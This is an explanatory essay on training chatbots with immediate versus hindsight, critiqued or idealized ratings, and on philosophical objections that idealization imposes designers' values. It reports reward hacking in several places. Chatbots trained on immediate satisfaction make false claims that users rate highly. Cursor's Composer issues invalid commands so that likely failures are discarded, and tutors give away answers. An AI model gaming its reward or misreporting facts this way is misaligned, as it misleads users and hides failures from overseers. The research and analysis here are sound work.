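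The instructions told these customers to give the lowest satisfaction score to a chatbot that provided misleading or incorrect information. They still gave top scores to false claims because they couldn't tell that the claims were false.

### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues next ran a study with 200 paid participants in the United States. Each was told which product feature to look for and did one shopping task with a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B and trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. Participants could ask about the feature and the price, then bought a product or left, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product had the feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

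| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were nearly identical, so a developer comparing the chatbots by those ratings would have had no reason to choose the more truthful one. The differences in the other three rows are large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p-values of 0.00005 or less). People advised by the standard chatbot would have done better on average by leaving the shop, which scores 0.

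Liang and colleagues found that immediate ratings were positively correlated with utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but found no significant relationship among those who used the standard one. How far a developer can trust immediate ratings therefore depends partly on the chatbot being rated. Once training has rewarded a chatbot for raising users' expectations, their first impressions carry little information about how well it served them.

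The second rating is also incomplete, because people who left without buying learned nothing new. If a chatbot wrongly told someone that no product qualified, she had no reason to lower its rating.

### Truthfulness and sycophancy elsewhere

Liang and colleagues also gave the chatbots general tests, after training them only on shopping. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt models into common falsehoods, the hindsight-trained model was more accurate than the standard one. Results for Llama-3-8B on three other tests were:

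| Test | Before training | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding invented facts (TrustLLM, higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Spotting invented answers (HaluEval, higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Changing answers to suit the user (TrustLLM, lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |

The results on invented facts suggest that learning to be honest about televisions carried over a little to other subjects. On HaluEval, hindsight training mostly avoided the damage that training on immediate ratings did. Sycophancy scores improved by less than two points, which is too little to conclude much from. The sycophancy test also measures whether answers shift when the user's stated preferences change, which is narrower than the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

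### Errors in the simulator

A less capable simulator worked nearly as well. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own training, PPO still reached a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 using the larger model. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for trying to distort them. But a consistent mistake still misdirects training. If the simulator predicts that airlines turn away only 2% of such travellers, hindsight ratings will favour A just as immediate ratings do. The rater also sees the conversation, so the chatbot's charm can still affect her rating directly.

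A developer might try to improve a simulator by asking a judge which of two predicted outcomes came closer to what happened, then training on the answers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, tried this on a small model that already predicted accurately what would happen when a robot arm pushed a cube. The judge was truthful, but an outcome that never occurs in a given situation can still win comparisons by being closer to the truth than its rival. Bradley-Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto such outcomes.

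Suppose that in the passport case 60% of travellers board, 40% are turned away, and nobody is merely delayed. A delay lies between the two outcomes, so it beats "turned away" whenever the traveller boards and beats "boards" whenever she is turned away. If the judge compares all three pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry fitting gives a delay a probability of about one third and lowers the probability of being turned away to about 25%. Shi and colleagues avoided this distortion by using a formula that accounted for the judge's rule, or by training on the outcomes themselves. They tested only one task and one model, but the best fit they calculated before training predicted the model's result after training, which is good evidence that the Bradley-Terry formula caused the distortion.

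Chance causes another problem, which the shopping tasks don't have because a television either has 8K resolution or lacks it. Suppose a rater sees one simulated trip for A and one for B. In 60 comparisons out of 100, the traveller who followed A boards without trouble, while the one who followed B spends an hour on the phone. In the other 40, the traveller who followed A is left at the airport. If raters always pick the better trip, A wins by 60 to 40, even though its hindsight value is −8 and B's is −1. A designer could prevent this by showing raters a summary of 100 simulated trips, so that they see how often A fails.

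### Missing facts and reflection on values

A language model supplied the training ratings in place of people. Liang and colleagues tested the model on ten tasks, each judged by 30 people, and its choice of shop matched the majority's every time. If the true rate of agreement were 80%, ten matches out of ten would happen about 11% of the time. Comparing the model with the majority also leaves out how many people disagreed, and the task gave participants little to disagree about because they had been told what they needed.

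The utility score also reflects the researchers' choices. They set the penalty for a bad purchase equal to the reward for a perfect one, and gave a score of zero to a product that almost fits. But someone whose fridge has just broken might prefer a poor replacement to none.

Liang and colleagues report a case in which hindsight about a purchase left out a cheaper alternative. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it, which scores about 0.81. The simulator reported only on the dishwasher she bought, so she couldn't penalize the chatbot for omitting the cheaper one. In a version they call oracle hindsight, where the rater gets the full information, satisfaction and utility rose together.

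The experiments therefore support correcting ratings for missing facts. They did not test what people prefer on reflection, since no participant had to decide whether she really needed an 8K television or would rather have a chatbot that talked her out of it. Simulated trips can show raters that A leaves people stranded, but not whether a traveller should get B or the blunt "no, renew it first", since both get her to the consulate in time.

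### Later training on outcomes

In most later experiments, outcomes were better training data than reactions, but the experiments also show how outcomes can mislead. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had a small language model shop for simulated users by day and fine-tuned it each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge used the true outcome, the model's score on separate test tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts and could see the user's reaction, its score peaked at 52 around day 6 and fell to 5 by the end of a year.

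Kongsilp also built a separate model to read users' reactions. An early version mistook politeness for approval, giving the top score when a shopper warmly thanked the agent for trying and left, although the agent had bought nothing. Three of five runs collapsed after a night of training on one to three such cases. A stricter version learned only from clear verdicts, and four of its five runs nearly matched outcome training for two weeks. But clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 those four runs had fallen to scores between 9 and 22. A developer who replaces many quick ratings with a few reliable ones may face the same trade-off.

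On customer-service tasks, simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking. The stricter version interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it chose for training had failed even though the customer thanked the agent. This fits Liang and colleagues' diagnosis, because users' reactions can't reflect facts they don't know. But even training on true outcomes lowered the overall score on these tasks, possibly because the lessons covered some skills much better than others.

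Work on AI tutors shows the effect of stopping a simulation too early. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) trains a tutor on whether a simulated student can solve a problem after their conversation. The tutor could raise the student's success rate by giving away the solution, so the training also has to reward good teaching. The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reports that pushing for an immediate solution in simulated training did make tutors give away solutions more often. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) rewards a tutor partly for the predicted chance that the student's next reply will be correct. Neither training project tested its tutor on real students or trained it on what students remember later.

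Better simulators may help. *StudentSim* (2026) trained one on real chess students' records and rewarded a tutor when its guidance led the simulated student to a better move. Competitive players who read the tutors' guidance judged this tutor better than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student, but nobody measured whether real students improved.

Developers can also train models on real users' behaviour. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on whether users keep its edits. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. In a comparison on live users, the share of edits that survived rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and both measures track much the same behaviour that Cursor trained for. A user may also keep an edit because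 she hasn't noticed a bug in it.

Composer also found ways to avoid bad outcomes without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. A chatbot scored like the one in Liang and colleagues' shop could avoid bad outcomes in a similar way, because a customer who leaves without buying scores 0. A chatbot answering passport questions could do so by sending every traveller to the consulate, including those whose passports are fine.

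*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that effects on people's well-being appear late and are hard to observe at scale, so developers rely on quicker substitutes such as engagement. Simulated users could provide earlier evidence of these effects, but *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains such simulators, tests its method only on a panel of nine simulated users and doesn't measure users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare. It also warns that simulators built on different models may share the same biases.

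## The objection that idealization replaces raters' values with the designer's

Someone has to decide where a simulated trip ends, what a critique mentions and how many weeks to wait before asking a rater again. In every method for revising ratings, that person is the designer. Critics can therefore argue that "what raters would prefer if they were informed" often means what the designer prefers. The objection has four steps:

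1. To revise a preference, a designer must choose which facts the rater sees, in what order, how long she has and when to stop.
2. Different choices lead the same rater to different preferences.
3. The rater's own preferences don't settle which choice is right.
4. So the designer partly decides the result, and the revised preference is partly the designer's.

"Partly" could mean anything from hardly at all to almost entirely. How much the objection matters depends on how often different procedures give different results and how far raters' own aims determine the procedure.

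### Designers shape immediate judgments too

Designers make the same kinds of choices when they collect immediate judgments. They decide to show raters no extra facts, allow perhaps half a minute and accept the first answer. They also recruit the raters, write their instructions, check their work and combine their votes.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, where the researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". The researchers wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In Anthropic's 2022 study, the researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and didn't select them for agreement. But they discussed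 hard cases with the workers, and Coyne thinks this mixed the researchers' judgments into the workers' own.

A developer who leaves ratings alone still influences them. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler make a similar argument about a cafeteria. Customers tend to pick the food displayed most prominently, so the director affects what they eat however she arranges the counter. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should arrange it to make customers better off, as the customers themselves judge it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reply that this works only if customers' judgments about what is good for them don't also depend on the arrangement, because otherwise the director has no fixed standard to aim for.

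The cafeteria argument shows that immediate judgments aren't neutral, but some kinds of influence give the designer more control than others. A designer who writes a briefing on passport rules knows which answer it will favour, while one who sets a half-minute limit may not, although she could guess if she had read the research on flattery. The better a designer can predict the effect of a choice, the more easily she can use it to get the result she wants.

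### How often the procedure changes the result

Infante and colleagues describe experiments in which irrelevant details changed people's choices. In one, by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and then chose whether to sell it back for the same sums. Both groups could leave with the same things. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Receiving the mug first is a poor reason for valuing it twice as highly, but that doesn't show which value is the mistake.

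In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. So a designer could change ratings just by choosing what time of day raters work.

But this doesn't mean that every comparison depends on the procedure. Suppose four teams write accurate briefings for the passport question, and each briefing goes to a different random group of 100 raters. The raters compare the false answer A with the hedged, true answer B, and then compare B with the blunt answer D ("no, renew it first"). The figures are invented.

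| Briefing | Prefer B to A | Prefer D to B |
|---|---|---|
| The entry rule alone | 90 | 55 |
| The rule and how often airlines refuse boarding | 92 | 48 |
| The rule and interviews with stranded families | 95 | 71 |
| The rule and the cost of a new passport | 86 | 38 |

Raters prefer B to A whichever team writes the briefing, but their choice between B and D depends on the team. A designer who uses the third briefing and announces that informed raters prefer D has therefore largely produced that result herself. In these figures, the objection holds for B versus D but not for A versus B, and a designer can find out which comparisons it applies to by running the experiment.

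However, all four teams included the entry rule. A critic can fairly ask why the briefing had to include it, and whether the answer comes from the raters or the designer.

### Whether the rater's own aims settle the procedure

The philosopher David Enoch raised this question about theories of value in "Why Idealize?" (2005). According to the summary in Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Enoch compared a person's desires to a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check the watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and there would be no reason to check the battery. Some philosophers hold that things are good for a person because she wants them, so on their view her desires are like the second watch. Enoch argued that these philosophers have no reason to improve her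 desires first unless they believe there is a right answer for the improved desires to match. Getting more plausible results isn't a sufficient reason, because anyone can adjust a theory until it gives the results they already accept.

For many ratings, Enoch's argument supports the designer. Whether a country accepts a passport with four months left doesn't depend on what raters like. Showing a rater the entry rule before she judges whether A is true is therefore like checking a watch's battery before relying on it to tell the time. The argument is a problem only if raters' preferences are what make one answer better than another, which may be the case for how much hedging a traveller should put up with.

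Sobel replied that even then, the purpose of idealization is to give the person an accurate picture of the options. He describes a woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. In a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get. Similarly, many of the 73 raters who chose A probably wanted an answer that was both reassuring and true.

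Sobel compares idealization to a careful ice-cream tasting, in which people cleanse their palates between flavours, the order varies, and everyone is about equally hungry. These steps help people find out what each flavour is like, and the designer doesn't need to know which flavour will win. Sobel adds that asking what a fully informed person would want is a poor way to rig the result, because the answer is so hard to know.

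A designer can, however, know what her raters will want, because she can try five briefings on small groups and keep the one that produces the votes she likes. To prevent this, she could set the briefing, time limit and stopping point before anyone sees a vote. On Sobel's account, a fact belongs in the briefing if it helps the rater understand what getting the answer would be like. The entry rule and the hour on the phone to the consulate both qualify, but the designer's opinion that overconfidence is a vice doesn't. She would still have to decide how vividly to present the facts.

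Enoch responded to Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey has argued that both critics and defenders of idealization overlook the different roles it can play in a theory of this kind.

### The inner rational agent

Economists face a more practical version of the same problem. Many of them treat choices that break the rules of rational choice theory as mistakes, and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They argue that it treats a human being as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. The economists they criticize mostly don't explain how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

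Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise just like Joe, an ordinary man who is more likely to choose food that is prominently displayed. They ask whether the position of the cream cake on the counter would still affect SuperReasoner's choice. It might, because reasoning well doesn't determine whether someone wants cake. Infante and colleagues think economists are wrong to blame such choices on errors of reasoning. If so, a designer could remove every error from a rater's thinking and still not find a single fixed preference.

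Rules of consistency don't always identify one either. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. In expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, each prize has a value $u$. If getting nothing has a value of 0, the first preference means that

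$$u(500{,}000) > 0.10\,u(2{,}500{,}000) + 0.89\,u(500{,}000).$$

Subtracting $0.89\,u(500{,}000)$ from both sides gives

$$0.11\,u(500{,}000) > 0.10\,u(2{,}500{,}000),$$

which contradicts the second preference. The theory shows that the two choices conflict, but not which one the person should change.

Some economists would still make the correction on the person's behalf. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker discuss a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers about risk were inconsistent. They would estimate how far her answers depart from expected utility theory, remove those departures and choose accordingly. But she can't say whether she accepts the theory. A developer who corrects old ratings after the raters have left is in much the same position as the physician.

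Infante and colleagues accept some corrections. Energy companies often sell the same product at different prices, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest when the tariffs are complicated. An economist can reasonably call this a mistake, because nobody disputes that customers would rather pay less for the same energy. Similarly, a rater who wants an honest answer has no reason to want broken links or false passport rules. But there is no agreed ranking of a mug and a sum of money, or of two styles of passport answer.

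### Informed preferences without an inner agent

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, answers this objection with a weaker requirement than Harsanyi's. He defends only theories based on the informed preferences that people can actually form, not on idealized ones. An economist can specify what information and how much consistency a preference needs, then check which preferences qualify, without assuming that a hidden self already holds them.

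He also argues that inconsistent choices can be informative. If someone values a mug differently in different settings, an economist may still be able to report a range from the lowest to the highest plausible value. He cites the economist Douglas Bernheim, who calls a choice a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options, given the information available to her, and would otherwise have chosen differently. By this test, about 63 of the 73 votes for answer A are mistakes, because only 10 people would still choose A after reading the published rule.

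Fumagalli concedes that anyone reconstructing informed preferences typically has to make assumptions about what is good for people, and that how much information is enough can vary with the person and the choice. He thinks these assumptions come with the idea of welfare and would be hard for any theory to avoid. He may be right, but in AI training the designer makes them. His article is also mainly about measuring one person's welfare, not combining the preferences of many people. So he answers the charge of inventing an inner agent well, but only partly answers the objection about designers.

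Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, finds a similar difficulty within a single person. He examines the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of her would value, which had been roughly his own best guess. He groups his doubts under indeterminacy, circularity and passivity. Different procedures for idealizing a rater may produce versions of her that disagree, including about which procedure to trust. She can't ask her idealized self to choose the procedure, because she needs a procedure to find out what that self would say. And if she always waits for her idealized self's verdict, she avoids decisions that she has to make herself.

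Carlsmith is left with the more modest view that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and can choose how much authority to give the results of a procedure. This justifies correcting votes for A, because the raters already wanted a true answer, but it doesn't settle the choice between B and D. If raters who have read every briefing still give different answers, the designer should record the disagreement.

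These difficulties don't make first reactions authoritative. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) points out that if a person's approval were enough to make something right for her, she could never be mistaken and would have no reason to reflect. Raters do make mistakes, and some later acknowledge them.

### What a designer can do about it

One reply is to count only revisions that people make and endorse. This keeps a designer from attributing to a rater a preference she never expressed. But people can endorse a change for bad reasons. Someone whose rating changed after talking to the supposedly neutral ethics coach might well have approved of the new rating, and a paid rater may say yes because she wants more work. So the designer should show each rater what raters given other briefings saw, pay her the same whatever she says, and let her keep her first answer.

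Designers could let each rater choose the procedure, such as reading a critique, waiting a day or seeing a simulated trip. She would make that choice quickly and with little information, which is the circularity Carlsmith describes. But it would still be her own choice, which matters if the aim is to avoid imposing someone else's. The designer would still decide which options to offer, and raters who choose the quickest one may differ from the others in ways that affect their ratings.

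A designer could act only where several procedures agree. Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a similar rule for economists, in which one option counts as better than another only if the person is never seen choosing the second when the first is available. Infante and colleagues call the basic rule unhelpful because it leaves so many pairs unranked. Bernheim and Rangel can rank more pairs by ignoring choices people made while confused, but then someone has to decide who was confused.

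The rule also treats random slips as disagreement. Suppose a rater sees the same pair of answers under four briefings and picks the one she doesn't prefer 10% of the time. The chance that she gives the same answer all four times is

$$0.9^4 + 0.1^4 \approx 0.66,$$

so a designer who required perfect agreement would lose about a third of the raters even if the briefings had no effect. Comparing the groups' overall results avoids this. The designer would still have to choose the briefings, so she should have people who disagree with her write some of them.

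Publishing the procedure is a safeguard, because outsiders who can read the briefing may notice omissions that raters can't. But it doesn't make the procedure the raters' own.

**Keep both ratings.** A developer can store each rater's immediate and revised judgments, so that anyone with the data can see what the revision changed. Someone still has to decide how much each set counts in training. In the passport case, A leads B by about 1 point on the immediate ratings and trails by about 2.2 on the revised ones. If the revised ratings have a weight of $w$, A's lead is

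$$(1-w) \times 1 - w \times 2.2,$$

which falls to zero at $w \approx 0.31$. A designer who chooses 0.25 trains the chatbot towards the false answer, and one who chooses 0.4 trains it towards the true one. Keeping both ratings makes her choice of weight easy to see, but she still has to make it.

These remedies also work well together. A designer could prepare several briefings, finalize them before collecting votes, ask raters whether they stand by their revisions, and publish both the original and revised ratings. This would cost more than collecting one judgment per comparison, so she might do it for a sample and use the results to decide which kinds of question need the full process.

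### What raters are there to do

Whether a designer may correct a rater also depends on why she asked for the rater's judgment. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Some raters serve as an extension of the designer, applying her judgments to cases she has no time to read. A second group supplies evidence she lacks, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. A third group has authority, meaning some right to decide the matter, because its members represent the public.

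If raters are extending the designer's judgments, she is free to overrule them. The objection hardly applies to the InstructGPT researchers, for example, because they said openly that they were following their own preferences. Coyne thinks extension suits questions of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks.

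Correcting raters' judgments is easiest to defend when raters supply evidence about facts. If the question is whether a medication dose is right, a designer who shows a rater the reference table helps her answer more accurately, which is the job she was given. Correction is harder to defend when raters supply evidence about a community's opinions. Suppose the designer wants to know whether most people would be offended if a chatbot repeated the words of a song. Raters who have spent an hour reading about the history of those words may have wiser views, but they are no longer good examples of what most people think.

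Correcting raters' judgments is hardest to justify when the raters have the authority to decide. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks a decision to refuse raises questions of democratic legitimacy, so the public should have a say. On this model, raters resemble a small legislature. A designer can reasonably inform them before they vote, as long as people on each side can contest the briefing, but she can't rewrite the result because she thinks they would have voted differently after more thought. Dropping inconsistent raters is also harder to justify, because it removes some of the public's representatives.

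Coyne argues, however, that raters have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Few groups of paid raters meet either condition. A designer who overrides their majority vote is therefore usually not overriding a democratic decision or defying the public.

Ordinary users don't fit neatly into any of these roles. A traveller who rates an answer to her own question doesn't represent anyone else, but she has a special claim over how a chatbot treats her. That is a good reason to let her ask for blunt answers in her own conversations, even if her rating shouldn't decide how the chatbot talks to everyone.

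A single passport rating can involve several roles. Coyne recommends that developers separate the qualities they care about and collect ratings on each with a method that suits it. A designer could then correct raters about the entry rule, ask a representative group how much hedging people should put up with, and set the tone herself. She would still have to decide how much weight to give each quality. Coyne acknowledges this and suggests asking which of the three roles should settle it.

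He is more worried about designers who misdescribe what they are doing. A company might present its ratings as the judgment of experts or the public while selecting raters who agree with it and overruling the rest. If the chatbot then causes harm, some of the blame seems to fall on the raters, even though the company made the decisions. Coyne links this to "agency laundering", in which a company hides who decided. The term has little to do with Goodin's laundering of preferences.

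### What the designer controls in each method

The table lists the main choices a designer makes in each practical method, with an example of how each could tilt the passport ratings.

| Method | What the designer chooses | How this could tilt the result | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | Instructions, layout, time limit, who rates | A short limit favours the confident answer | Vary the time limit and the order of answers |
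| Consistency filtering | Which questions count as equivalent, and the cut-off for dropping a rater | Keeps people who always pick the flat yes | Compare with dropping the same number of raters at random |
| Delayed re-rating | How long to wait, what event triggers the question, what reminder to show | Asks only travellers whose trips went wrong | Also ask a random group at random times |
| Critiques | Who writes them, which facts they include, which answer they attack | Mentions the call to the consulate but not the missed flight | Give other raters an opposing critique |
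| Deliberation | Participants, briefing, experts, length of discussion | Invites experts who all favour blunt answers | Let each side approve the briefing |
| Simulated outcomes | The simulator, what it knows, when it stops, which outcomes raters see | Stops when the traveller books | Check against airline records and show many trips |

Critiques and simulated outcomes give the designer the most direct control over ratings, because she supplies the information that changes them. With delayed re-rating, raters learn most of that information from events, so she has less influence over the result. But the Claude data suggest that events don't correct every kind of error, so a designer who chose the method that gave her the least influence would sometimes leave raters misinformed.

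### Standards that developers write down

Developers also train models on written principles, using an AI system instead of a rater to judge answers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its chatbot's values and behaviour, and states that the document plays a crucial role in training. Carlsmith, who wrote about the limits of idealized values, is one of its two lead authors, and several Claude models contributed.

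The constitution is openly Anthropic's account of what it wants. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, Anthropic consulted outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, and gives Claude extra instructions on sensitive subjects such as medical advice. According to an article in the law and national security publication Lawfare, the document's importance will depend partly on who gets to shape it and how Anthropic applies it. In an article quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany welcomes the constitution's publication because outsiders can now examine the designers' approach critically. Publication helps outsiders check for misattribution, but the public didn't write the principles.

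According to Coyne's analysis of this kind of training, designers who write specific principles pass on some of their own preferences. The AI system that applies the principles also draws on the human writing it learned from, which may reflect common opinion, careful moral thought or a mixture. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group of people chooses the principles, so the AI system extends that group's judgment instead of the company's, although it still has to interpret the principles.

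A further difficulty is that a principle can refer to a user's reflective preferences and still be applied without asking her. Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to encourage only the kinds of reliance that a user would endorse on reflection. In conversation the chatbot judges what she would endorse, and in training an AI grader may do so. Both are predicting what a person would think under conditions that the principle doesn't specify, and they base the prediction largely on what other people have written.

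One traveller may be happy never to learn how passport rules work, while another may want to be able to check them herself. Without information about them, a chatbot can't predict which kind of reliance each would endorse, but it can ask. The developer could also interview some users after they have had time to think, and compare their answers with the chatbot's predictions. If the chatbot predicted that 100 of these users were comfortable with their reliance and only 70 agreed, the developer would know that judging reliance by what users would endorse was giving them less say than it seemed to.

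Interviews can't catch every error, because long-time users may have grown used to relying on the chatbot. To guard against this, the developer could ask users early on what they want to be able to do themselves, and have the chatbot remind them of their answer later. A user who had changed her mind could then say so.
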